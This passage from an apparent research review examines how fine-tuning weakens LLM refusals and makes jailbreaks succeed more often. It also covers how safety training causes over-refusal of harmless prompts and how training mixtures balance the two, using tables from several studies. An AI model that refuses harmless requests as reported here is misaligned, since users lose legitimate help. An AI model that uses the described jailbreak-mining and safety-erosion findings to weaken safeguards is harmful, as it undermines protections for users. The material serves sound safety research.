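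On the seven main models, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming instructions in 15. The median rises in harmful compliance were 22, 22 and 15 points. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals unchanged, although the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Training all the weights weakened refusal more than LoRA did. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.7% of the harmful requests at first, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the three instruction datasets, and 54% to 84% after full training on them.

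Runs that differed only in their random seed ended a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. Fraser and colleagues saw similar variation in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After four epochs of training on Dolly, it complied with 73% to 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A single run on each dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is safer than another.

Cao and colleagues used only plain harmful requests, but a model can become easier to jailbreak while still refusing plain requests. In *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three chat models on harmless specialist data and tested them on 5,000 plain harmful questions and 5,000 in jailbreak form. The table shows their results for Llama 3. In the reformatted data, another model had rewritten the answers as itemised lists with clear headings.

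| Training data | Plain requests that succeed | Jailbreaks that succeed | Plain, after reformatting | Jailbreaks, after reformatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 36.7% | – | – |
| Python code | 4.3% | 73.4% | 2.7% | 36.7% |
| Science and technology | 3.7% | 57.3% | 1.5% | 32.2% |
| Medicine | 15.3% | 95.8% | 4.5% | 70.3% |

The Python data doubled the success rate of jailbreaks, but a developer who tested only plain requests would have seen no harm. The maths problems that seemed safe in Cao's study might also make jailbreaks more likely to succeed. The other two models, Mistral and Qwen2, are less informative here because 94% and 87% of jailbreaks succeeded against them before any training.

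Answer format and identity statements, such as "as an AI", both influenced safety. One dataset, on Singaporean culture, had thousands of answers with such statements and barely affected safety. When Li and colleagues gave its answers the format of the medical data, Llama 3 still answered just 3.1% of plain harmful requests. When they also removed the identity statements, it answered 39.3%. Removing them made much less difference to Qwen2, which went from 4.3% to 5.8%, so identity statements don't reliably preserve safety.

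### Does the model forget what is harmful?

Qi and colleagues proposed two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety. Training on new data might make the model forget its safety training, or training for helpfulness might conflict with harmlessness, much like the competing objectives behind some jailbreaks. If forgetting were the cause, a fine-tuned model should be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

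Cao and colleagues tested this prediction with probes of the models' hidden states. They trained the probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions, to check whether the models still stored the information in the same way. Retraining the probes for each version would have shown only that the information was still present. Like Zhao and colleagues, who found separate signals for harm and refusal, they took readings at the last token of the request and at the last token before the answer.

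Measured at the end of the request, the distance between harmful and harmless requests stayed at 97% to 113% of its original size in all 138 versions, including one that answered 92% of the harmful requests. Measured just before the answer, the median distance was 38% of the original in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and those that the model went on to answer had moved furthest. On a scale where harmless requests average 0 and harmful ones average 1, a question about robbing a bank fell from 1.02 to 0.52 at this point after training on Alpaca, but stayed at 1.01 after training on school maths.

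Forgetting therefore doesn't explain the weaker refusals well. The models still detect the harm but refuse less, which fits the argument in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) that harmless fine-tuning disrupts the link between the harm signal and refusal. However, the signal may not be fully intact, because on harmful and harmless requests from sources not used to train the probes, the versions with weakened refusals kept 84% of the original distance at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether altering the signal before the answer would restore refusals, so its decline may accompany the weaker refusals without causing them.

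### New content or the act of training?

Further training might damage refusals simply by changing the weights, whatever the data contain. To separate this effect from that of the data, Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Dolly and Alpaca. They then trained the model on these answers, using five random seeds, and compared it with versions trained on the original answers.

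The model complied with harmful requests much less often after training on its own answers. With the Dolly questions, safety improved after one pass through the data, then fell slightly below its starting level. Fraser and colleagues concluded that new content or format causes most of the loss in safety.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison changes more than the content. A model's own answers give training very little to correct. If they are random samples from the model, the average push on the weights at the start of training is exactly zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers must always add up to 1:

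$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)=0$$

As in the DPO formula, π_θ is the model's probability for an answer, and ∇_θ is the direction in which a change to the weights increases a quantity fastest. Someone else's answers do push the weights in a consistent direction. The experiment therefore rules out the mechanics of training as the main cause, but it doesn't show whether unfamiliar content is harmful in itself or only because it moves the weights further. It is also unclear which models the experiment started from. The paper describes them as instruction-tuned but links to base models, which would have refused few requests even before this training.

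Other results support this. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a version of Qwen3-4B trained on its own answers had an attack success rate of 11.4%, compared with 26.2% for a version trained on answers from the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, the stronger model's answers raised the utility score from 63.7% to 69.0%. The reformatting result may have a similar explanation. Li and colleagues used a Llama model to rewrite the answers, so the new versions were probably closer to what Llama 3 would have written.

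Training a model on its own safe answers can make it less safe, depending on the training method. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) found that ordinary SFT on a model's own safe answers to 20 harmful prompts slightly reduced its compliance with harmful requests. When they instead repeated a form of self-training in which each updated model taught the next, compliance rose sharply, even though the first model had answered all 20 prompts safely.

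### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether refusals last longer when the safety data differ from the data used in later fine-tuning. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own safe models by training Llama 2 base models on 52,000 general conversations and 1,000 or 5,000 refusal examples. From a pool of about 7,700 refusal examples, they selected those most similar to the later task, those least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity by comparing hidden states at the final token of each example.

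They then trained these models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and counted harmful answers on a separate safety test.

| Model | Refusal examples | Later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5,000 | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B | 1,000 | Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
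| 7B | 1,000 | SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 13B | 5,000 | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar refusal examples gave the safest model in every row of the table and in the three comparisons on harmless data that it omits. The largest gap between the most and least similar sets was 10.3 points, in the last row, and most gaps were much smaller. The scores imply a test of about 300 prompts. On a test of that size, two rates near 40% must differ by roughly 8 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any single gap.

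Similarity can't fully explain these results, because the random set did worst in the second row, where it should have fallen in the middle. When the later data consisted of 100 deliberately harmful examples, the 7B model with 5,000 dissimilar refusals also did slightly worse than the one with similar refusals (69.7% versus 67.0%). Even the best choice of refusal examples prevented little of the damage. With 5,000 refusals, the 7B models gave harmful answers to about 7% of prompts before the Alpaca training and at least 39.7% after it.

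Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar examples use the same internal pathways, so later training overwrites the weights that produce refusals. This could also explain why trigger-matched data left models somewhat less safe than general data did in the study by Xue and colleagues, since those examples would change the weights that matter most for refusing.

### Training on constraints

None of these datasets was built to teach explicit constraints. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) instead used a training set with 19,000 examples of constraint following, kept only if the answers passed an automatic check, and 1,000 deliberately unsafe examples. It measured safety with AdvBench, a set of direct harmful requests.

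| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 73.6% | 83.0% | 2.7% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.5% | 84.4% | 2.5% | 48.9% |

The main comparison has no run on the 19,000 constraint examples alone, so the rise in ASR can't be attributed to better instruction following. The unsafe examples may account for nearly all of it. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues added them because fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened safety only inconsistently in their own trials. They identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, but errors from this method are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 45 points.

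Correcting the trained weights with CSULoRA lowered the Llama model's attack success rate to 1.7% while keeping 60% of its gain on IFEval. So most of what the model had learned about following constraints did not depend on its new willingness to answer harmful requests.

### What safety training costs in instruction following

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) reports the clearest losses, after further safety training of two instruction-tuned models on 10,000 examples. The table shows IFEval and StrongREJECT scores, where a higher StrongREJECT score means a safer model. The "mixed" columns are for runs that added 10,000 general examples.

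| Model | Safety training | IFEval | IFEval, mixed | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 67.3 | – | 56.6 | – |
| | SFT | 57.1 | 58.6 | 97.3 | 71.4 |
| | DPO | 41.2 | 64.5 | 97.7 | 57.3 |
| | SFT, then DPO | 43.3 | 59.2 | 99.9 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 64.3 | – | 44.8 | – |
| | SFT | 57.3 | 53.4 | 90.5 | 70.4 |
| | DPO | 63.2 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 46.9 |
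| | SFT, then DPO | 51.9 | 56.9 | 95.5 | 73.2 |

Some of these losses are far too large to be noise. If each of IFEval's 541 prompts counts as a pass or a fail, a score near 65% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a margin of nearly 6. Llama's losses of 10 to 26 points and Qwen's loss of 12 points after both stages clearly exceed that margin. Qwen's 7-point loss after SFT barely exceeds it, and its 1-point loss after DPO could easily be chance. These margins don't account for variation between training runs, and the table reports no repeated runs.

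Adding general data to the safety data restored most of Llama's IFEval score after DPO, but removed almost all of the safety gain. It lowered Qwen's IFEval score after SFT. In all six comparisons, the model trained on the mixed data was much less safe than the one trained on safety data alone.

Learning to refuse could make a model worse at counting words or formatting a list in at least two ways. The model may start refusing some of the test prompts, and a refusal usually breaks the user's constraints. It may also copy the style of safety answers, which rarely have to obey a word limit. Counting the refusals among the newly failed IFEval prompts would help to distinguish these explanations. Safety training damaged instruction following more than general knowledge. After DPO, Llama lost 26 points on IFEval but only 5 on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects.

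Safety training does not always have this drawback. *DACE* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models against an attacker that kept generating new jailbreaks. The reward penalised both harmful answers and refusals of harmless prompts, and half of the starting prompts were harmless.

| Model | WildJailbreak ASR before | WildJailbreak ASR after | IFEval before | IFEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
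| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 6.8% | 74.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 58.3% | 7.5% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9% | 11.8% | 73.6% | 72.8% |

All three changes in IFEval are well within the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B lost under 1 point with reinforcement learning, but 10 to 26 points in the SFT and DPO experiments. Reinforcement learning may lower the score less because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. But the two studies also used different data, so the harmless prompts in the training and the penalty for refusing them could explain the difference equally well.

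For reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the *safety tax* as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training on direct refusals reduced the reasoning accuracy of two models by 15.2 and 14.6 points. Training on SafeChain, a safety dataset whose answers include reasoning, reduced accuracy less but also restored less safety. The length of the reasoning in the safety examples also seems to matter. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter reasoning gave a better balance between safety and accuracy. These losses are in problem solving, so a model could have them and still follow instructions such as a word limit.

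### A theory of the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analysed mathematically what happens when a developer trains a safe model on a new task and adds safety examples to protect its refusals. The original safety data are often unavailable, so the developer uses a substitute. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda L_{\text{substitute safety}}$$

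where each *L* measures how improbable the model finds the desired answers, and λ sets the emphasis on safety. The analysis assumes that these measures stay within limits and that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the desired answers exactly.

Their first result limits how far the model can fall short on the original safety data. The limit shrinks as λ grows and as the substitute becomes more similar to the original, in both its prompts and its answers. Their second result limits the shortfall on the new task:

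$$\text{task shortfall}\le\lambda\sum_{x\in\text{both datasets}}\hat D(x)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

The sum covers only the prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. D̂(x) is prompt *x*'s share of the safety data, and D_KL measures how much the desired safety answers μ̂ differ from the desired task answers μ_f. If λ is 0.5, shared prompts make up a tenth of the safety data, and D_KL is 2 for each, the shortfall is at most 0.5 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.1. If the datasets share no prompts, the shortfall is zero.

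Similarity between the old and new safety data therefore helps, but overlap between safety and task data causes problems when their answers conflict. The second point broadly agrees with experiments by Hsiung and colleagues, although they measured degrees of resemblance, whereas overlap in the theory means only identical prompts.

That difference shows the theory's main omission, which is how training on one prompt affects a model's responses to others. Over-refusal and jailbreaks arise from these effects, but the proof excludes them by relying on an ideal model that gives perfect task answers to every task prompt and perfect safety answers to every other prompt. The results are also upper limits on loss, so they don't prove that some loss is unavoidable, although "fundamental trade-offs" in the title suggests it is.

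Chen and colleagues also analysed a method that keeps the weights close to those of the original safe model. It limits the loss of safety without extra safety data, but in their experiments it also limited how well the model could learn the task. Those experiments provide little evidence about refusals, because Chen and colleagues used Orca, a general instruction set, as the "safety" dataset and measured how well the models predicted its answers instead of how they responded to harmful requests.

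### Are better instruction followers easier to jailbreak?

Many jailbreaks consist of elaborate instructions that a model must understand and follow for the attack to work. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) found that weak models often failed to give unsafe answers mainly because they followed instructions poorly. Teaching such a model to follow instructions better could make it more vulnerable, even if its willingness to refuse stayed the same.

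Among more capable models, the few direct comparisons show no such pattern. Before the *DACE* training, Qwen2.5-14B had the highest IFEval score of the three models and the lowest attack success rate. Among the four models tested by Zheng and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded three times as often on one of the two best instruction followers as on the other. Seven models from two studies are too few to show whether a pattern exists, especially as they also differ in their safety training.

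Changes within a single model are more informative, and they show that safety can change a lot while instruction following barely changes. *DACE* cut attack success by more than 50 points with almost no effect on IFEval. In the repeated self-training studied by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-14B answered rose from 31% to 97%, but its IFEval score did not fall, so a developer monitoring only instruction following would have missed the change. Training a model on constraint-following data alone and tracking jailbreak success as its IFEval score rises would answer the question more directly. The *CSULoRA* study came close to this experiment, but it also used 1,000 unsafe examples, so its results can't isolate the effect of constraint-following data.

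## Which kinds of training data does a balanced mixture need?

Safety data can damage instruction following, and general instruction data can damage refusals, so a developer who wants both behaviours needs both safety and general instruction data. The table lists six kinds of data and the failure to expect when a mixture lacks one of them. Four kinds cover harmful and harmless requests, each in plain and jailbreak-shaped wording. The other two teach a model to be generally helpful and to obey constraints.

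| Kind of example | Answer in the training data | Usual failure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Refusal | The model helps with plainly stated harm |
| Jailbreaks | Refusal | The model refuses plain requests but answers disguised ones |
| Borderline benign prompts | Helpful answer | The model refuses questions with alarming words, such as "kill a Python process" |
| Jailbreak-shaped benign prompts | Helpful answer | The model refuses long role-plays and similar set-ups, whatever they ask for |
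| General instruction data | Helpful answer | The model answers everyday requests less well |
| Constraint-following data | Answer that meets every constraint | The model breaks word limits and output formats |

### Leaving out one ingredient

The four-part safety design comes from WildJailbreak, the training set in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests and as many borderline benign prompts. Language models then rewrote both groups in the style of jailbreaks, producing 82,728 harmful and 78,706 harmless prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. Each harmful jailbreak prompt reuses the refusal written for the original request, so the model learns to respond the same way whether or not the request is disguised.

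The researchers tested what each part of WildJailbreak contributes by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on about 300,000 general examples plus different parts of the dataset. They first removed refusals from the general data, because some answers began by refusing and then complied. The table's three attack columns show the share of harmful prompts that succeeded, and the last two columns show the share of harmless prompts that the model refused.

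| Safety data added | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Jailbreaks (WildJailbreak) | Jailbreaks from another collection | Borderline benign refused (XSTest) | Jailbreak-shaped benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 8.4% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Plain prompts, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-shaped prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 6.8% | 2.8% |
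| Harmful prompts in both wordings | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 10.0% | 54.4% |
| Direct harmful requests only | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| Jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 7.2% | 54.8% |

Training on plain prompts gave little protection against WildJailbreak's jailbreaks. Training on jailbreak-style prompts still let a fifth of direct harmful requests succeed, even though undisguised harm is easier to recognise. The model seems to have learned to refuse requests based more on their form than on the harm they share.

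Leaving out borderline benign prompts did much less damage than leaving out jailbreak-shaped ones. Among the models trained on plain prompts, omitting the borderline benign prompts raised XSTest refusals from 6.4% to 10.4%, an increase of ten prompts out of 250. The paper calls all four parts of the mixture indispensable, but this result only weakly supports including borderline benign prompts. The many helpful general answers in the mixture may have limited the damage.

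Training on harmful prompts increased over-refusal much more in experiments without that protection. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful prompts with safe answers, and its refusals on XSTest rose from 11% to 47%. Adding 3,000 borderline benign prompts reduced them to 6%, but refusals on a jailbreak test also fell, from 81% to 74%. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. Training on refusals alone raised XSTest refusals from 2% to 74%, although few of XSTest's questions are about politics. When Li and colleagues trained on only the over-refusal half of their dataset, the model became much less safe.

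The WildJailbreak results also suggest that harmless examples can improve safety. Jailbreaks from the other collection succeeded 44.3% of the time when the model was trained on jailbreaks alone, and 16.0% when harmless prompts written in the same style were added. If half the prompts in a style are harmless, the style no longer predicts whether the model should refuse, so the model has to learn to detect harmful content. The version trained on both kinds probably also had more training examples, which could account for part of the gain.

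None of these experiments tested explicit constraints. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, reports the effect of removing one kind of data from the SFT mixture for Llama 3.1 8B. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Data removed | IFEval | Safety score | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.8 | 93.1 | 12.4 |
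| Safety data | 71.0 | 74.7 | 12.4 |
| Persona data | 53.6 | 93.9 | 13.5 |
| WildChat, a set of real conversations | 70.1 | 95.2 | 7.5 |

The persona data are synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented people, and they include 29,980 constraint-following examples as well as mathematics and programming problems. The constraint-following examples probably explain most of the 19-point difference on IFEval, since removing the mathematics data alone lowered the score by only 2 points. But GPT-4o wrote these examples using the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval tests, so the gain may overstate how well the model follows unfamiliar constraints.

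Safety data did not visibly reduce instruction following in this mixture, whereas further safety training caused large losses in a finished Llama model. Teaching a model to refuse while it learns many other skills may disturb those skills less than teaching it to refuse afterwards, though the two experiments also used different data. The Alpaca runs by Cao and colleagues showed that general data still need refusal examples alongside them.

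### Choosing jailbreaks that the model fails on

WildJailbreak contains many jailbreaks that a particular model already resists. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, therefore used each model's own failures to choose its training prompts. They sampled 5,000 of WildJailbreak's jailbreaks and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three safety classifiers labelled every answer, and the majority decided whether it was harmful. The difficulty of a prompt *x* is its *harmful rate*:

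$$h(x)=\frac{\text{number of harmful answers to }x}{64}$$

A prompt with 16 harmful answers has a harmful rate of 0.25. About half of the prompts never produced a harmful answer, so there was no failure to correct. Five prompts for Llama-3-8B and eight for Llama-3.2-3B never produced a safe answer to train on. The researchers removed both groups, which left 2,388 prompts for Llama-3-8B and 2,488 for Llama-3.2-3B. For each remaining prompt, they picked one of the model's safe answers at random as the training answer.

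They prepared jailbreak-shaped benign prompts in a similar way. The model answered each prompt four times, and the researchers kept the prompt if at least one answer was not a refusal. They then built five training sets:

- *Hard* contains the half of the jailbreaks with the highest harmful rates, hardest first.
- *Random* contains a random half of the same jailbreaks.
- *Control* contains an equal number of ordinary harmless prompts, each with an answer from the model.
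- *Hard-Mixed* alternates the prompts in Hard with jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, one for one.
- *Random-Mixed* does the same with the prompts in Random.

Each jailbreak has the same training answer in every set, so any difference between Hard and Random must come from which prompts were chosen or their order. The table shows results on WildJailbreak's test prompts and on ordinary harmless prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix. "Long control" has as many examples as the mixed sets.

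| Training set | 8B: jailbreak ASR | 8B: jailbreak-shaped benign refused | 8B: ordinary benign refused | 3B: jailbreak ASR | 3B: jailbreak-shaped benign refused | 3B: ordinary benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% | 11.8% | 17.6% | 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% | 0.9% | 91.4% | 43.5% |
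| Long control | 13.6% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 15.7% | 15.2% | 3.9% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |
| Random-Mixed | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 6.8% | 52.4% | 13.7% |

Training on jailbreaks alone cut the attack success rate to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused many harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. They refused 74% to 94% of these prompts across two tests, one of them from WildGuardMix. Alternating the jailbreaks with benign prompts lowered that range to 30–51% for the larger model and 52–72% for the smaller one, but raised the attack success rate by 2 to 6 percentage points.

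The control run matters because any further training can change how often a model refuses. It contained no harmful prompts, yet it raised the larger model's refusals of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts by 10 points. Hard raised them by 61 points, so the jailbreak data caused most of the increase. For the smaller model, the control run lowered attack success from 20.1% to 11.8%, so the fall to 1.1% may overstate the benefit of the jailbreak data.

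The mixed sets also improved safety less consistently than the table suggests. On jailbreaks from WildGuardMix, the larger model's attack success rate was 3.2% before training, 2.9% after Hard-Mixed and 4.4% after Random-Mixed. These figures contradict the paper's description of the mixed models as well below the starting point on all three safety tests. The smaller model improved on the same jailbreaks, from 6.5% to 1.8% after Hard-Mixed and 3.8% after Random-Mixed.

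### Why refusals stayed high and the hardest prompts made them worse

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may lack the capacity to separate the two kinds of prompt. The way they selected the data offers another explanation, which applies to both models. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer *y* to a prompt *x* with probability *P*, and training uses one of its acceptable answers at random. At the start of training, the average push on the weights is

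$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\mid y\text{ acceptable}\right]=\nabla_\theta\log P=(1-P)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The factor 1 − *P* is the model's failure rate on the prompt so, other things being equal, a prompt that the model fails 50% of the time gets 25 times the weight of one that it fails 2% of the time.

For the larger model, the published distribution of harmful rates implies an average of about 38% in Hard. The model refused benign prompts 17.5% of the time in the original sample, but the filter removed the 9% of prompts that the model refused all four times, which were the ones that most needed correction. The refusal rate on the remaining benign prompts was only about 9%. By this rough estimate, the jailbreaks in Hard-Mixed pushed the model towards safe answers, many of them refusals, about four times as strongly as the benign prompts pushed it towards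 helpful ones.

The same calculation can explain why the hardest prompts improved safety but increased over-refusal. The average harmful rate in Random was about 21%, so the imbalance in Random-Mixed was roughly half as large as in Hard-Mixed. After training on Random-Mixed, the larger model resisted fewer jailbreaks than after Hard-Mixed, but it refused only 30.0% of jailbreak-shaped benign prompts, compared with 49.0%. Gupta and colleagues propose instead that easier jailbreaks teach the model finer distinctions. Selecting benign prompts by how often the model refuses them would help decide between the two explanations. If imbalance is the cause, this selection should reduce over-refusal even when all the jailbreaks are hard.

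Both mixed comparisons show a difference in the same direction in the two models, but each result comes from a single training run. Attack success differed by about 3 points between Hard-Mixed and Random-Mixed, while the control run alone changed the smaller model's rate by 8 points. Both models belong to the Llama 3 family, and the study did not measure instruction following.

### Writing borderline benign prompts

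A useful borderline prompt must be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. If every model already answers it, training on it changes little, and if it is harmful, a helpful answer teaches the model to comply with harmful requests.

FalseReject builds harmless prompts from material in harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues had a large Llama model extract the people, places, objects and concepts from harmful prompts and link them in a graph. Another model used the graph to write a harmless prompt that looked dangerous, then revised it in response to criticism until at least one model in a test panel refused it and it passed a final check for harmlessness. The graphs keep the prompts varied because each graph supplies a different set of subjects.

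EvoRefuse treats the task as a search. GPT-4o writes variants of a starting prompt that add sensitive words, strong emotion or an alarming context, and explains why each is harmless. One example asks for a recipe for a "dangerous cake" that could "explode with flavour" at a party. After GPT-4o has checked the variants for safety, each receives a score based on *K* answers from a target model:

$$F(x)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\hat p(\text{refusal}|y_k)+\frac{\lambda}{T_k}\log p_\theta(y_k|x)\right]$$

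The first term is high when a classifier recognises answer *y*ₖ as a refusal. The second, weighted by λ, is high when the target model assigns that answer a high probability, adjusted for its length *T*ₖ. The highest-scoring prompts therefore draw confident refusals. GPT-4o combines parts of high-scoring variants, and the search continues from the best candidate. The search sometimes accepts a lower-scoring candidate, which helps it avoid settling too early on one kind of wording. In a check of 582 test prompts made this way, three annotators rated an average of 93% safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe.

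CoCoNot covers reasons for not complying that are unrelated to danger. *Tulu 3* lists among its categories incomplete requests, requests that a model cannot carry out, questions without a definite answer and questions that treat the model as human. Asking a text-only model to describe a sound recording would fall into the second category. CoCoNot also contains *contrastive prompts*, which resemble such requests but should be answered. *Tulu 3* reports that these prompts helped prevent over-refusal. The dataset is small, with about 11,000 examples and a further set of about 900.

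Pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, can show more directly where harm begins. Neuwinger and colleagues blanked out the harmful phrases in a prompt and filled the gaps with harmless alternatives. López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful political prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same topic. Adding pairs to the training data reduced refusals of harmless prompts in new pairs from 32.9% to 4.2%, but also reduced refusals of the harmful ones from 91.9% to 87.7%. Xue and colleagues similarly found that benign data matched to the harmful prompts limit over-refusal better than general data.

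Including benign prompts may matter more than how developers make them. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, training on harmful data alone led to a 47% refusal rate on XSTest. Adding benign prompts lowered the rate to 10% with OR-Bench, 9% with PHTest, another existing dataset, and 6% with the researchers' own EvoRefuse data. EvoRefuse had a larger advantage on the researchers' own test, where the refusal rate was 32%, compared with 45% for OR-Bench and 39% for PHTest, but they had generated the test prompts with the same search method as the EvoRefuse training data.

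### Refusals, explanations and partial answers

Poor answers in a mixture can cause problems even when the prompts are well chosen. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, adding older public safety datasets raised HarmBench attack success from 59.1% to 66.0%. Those datasets contained pairs of answers for preference training, and the researchers trained on the preferred answer in each pair. They suggest that this answer was often a bad example to imitate, because it only had to be better than another poor answer.

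It is unclear whether stock refusals cause over-refusal. López-Ávila and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B once for a refusal to each harmful prompt and got no usable refusal for 19.9% of the prompts. They dropped these prompts from some versions of the training mixture, and in others paired them with neutral refusals borrowed from elsewhere in the dataset. When the mixture's harmless answers came from another model, over-refusal on XSTest was 25.2% with the borrowed refusals and 15.2% without them. When the harmless answers came from Qwen itself, the rates were similar, at 4.4% and 5.2%. The versions with borrowed refusals also contained about 8,000 more harmful prompts, so the wording of the refusals may not be what caused the larger gap.

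A partial answer can suit prompts that have both a harmless and a harmful reading. The training responses in FalseReject distinguish the two readings, answer the harmless one in detail, explain the risk in the other and end with a short summary. Neuwinger and colleagues separate harmless prompts that should get a full answer from those that should get a useful answer with certain details left out. For example, a question about how burglars choose houses could get advice on protecting a home but no instructions for breaking in.

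Zhang and colleagues added 1,300 examples from their FalseReject dataset to 12,000 general examples from the Tulu 3 mixture. For a Llama-3-8B base model, the useful safety rate on harmless prompts rose from 57.4% to 98.8% on FalseReject and from 44.6% to 64.7% on the hard subset of OR-Bench. Safety scores stayed the same or improved slightly. The smaller gain on OR-Bench suggests that some of what the model learned was specific to FalseReject's style.

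The useful safety rate also favours this kind of training because it counts a safe partial answer as a success even when the prompt is harmful. A model that gave a cautious partial answer to everything would score 100% on both harmful and harmless prompts. The results therefore show that the model refuses less without becoming more dangerous, but they do not show that it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The study also did not test constraint following, and a four-part answer could break a user's word limit.

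### The model's own answers or another model's

Safety training often works better when the answers come from the model being trained than when they come from a stronger one. In the experiment on political prompts, replacing another model's harmless answers with Qwen's own checked answers cut XSTest refusals from 15.2% to 5.2%, but modestly increased harmful answers. López-Ávila and colleagues caution that the dataset versions were not perfectly matched.

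Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found a similar advantage in DPO. They trained six models of about 7 billion parameters on preference pairs for the same 10,000 safety prompts, changing only where the answers came from. Attack success was lowest when the model being trained had written both answers and a scoring model had chosen between them. Some of the worst results came from pairing a preferred answer from GPT-4o or a larger model with a rejected answer from the model being trained. The source of the answers made little difference on general tests.

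Wang and colleagues propose that DPO can succeed by learning style. If GPT-4o writes every preferred answer, the model can distinguish preferred from rejected answers by their phrasing, without learning what makes one safer. Consistent with this, the training error fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier easily separated the preferred answers from the rejected ones. Wang and colleagues did not test pairs in which one other model wrote both answers, so the benefit of self-written answers may come from the shared style of each pair rather than from the model having written them itself. They also measured safety on only 100 prompts and did not test over-refusal.

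Developers still use stronger models to write training answers for general skills. The *Olmo 3* (2025) recipe replaced answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with newer ones from GPT-4.1 and added more instruction-following prompts. A model's own answers cannot teach it a skill it lacks, and it gives no usable answers to prompts on which it always fails. López-Ávila and colleagues reduced the number of such prompts by retrying each failed one with progressively stronger instructions to refuse, which left only 0.2% of prompts without a usable refusal. Gupta and colleagues had to drop some jailbreaks, and for these they propose that a safer model write the answer and the model in training reword it.

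## How much of each kind of data is needed?

A few hundred refusal examples can change how a model responds to direct harmful requests, and a few thousand can make it refuse harmless ones. The result also depends on the share of refusals in the training mixture and on which examples the developer picks. Many experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

### A few hundred refusals

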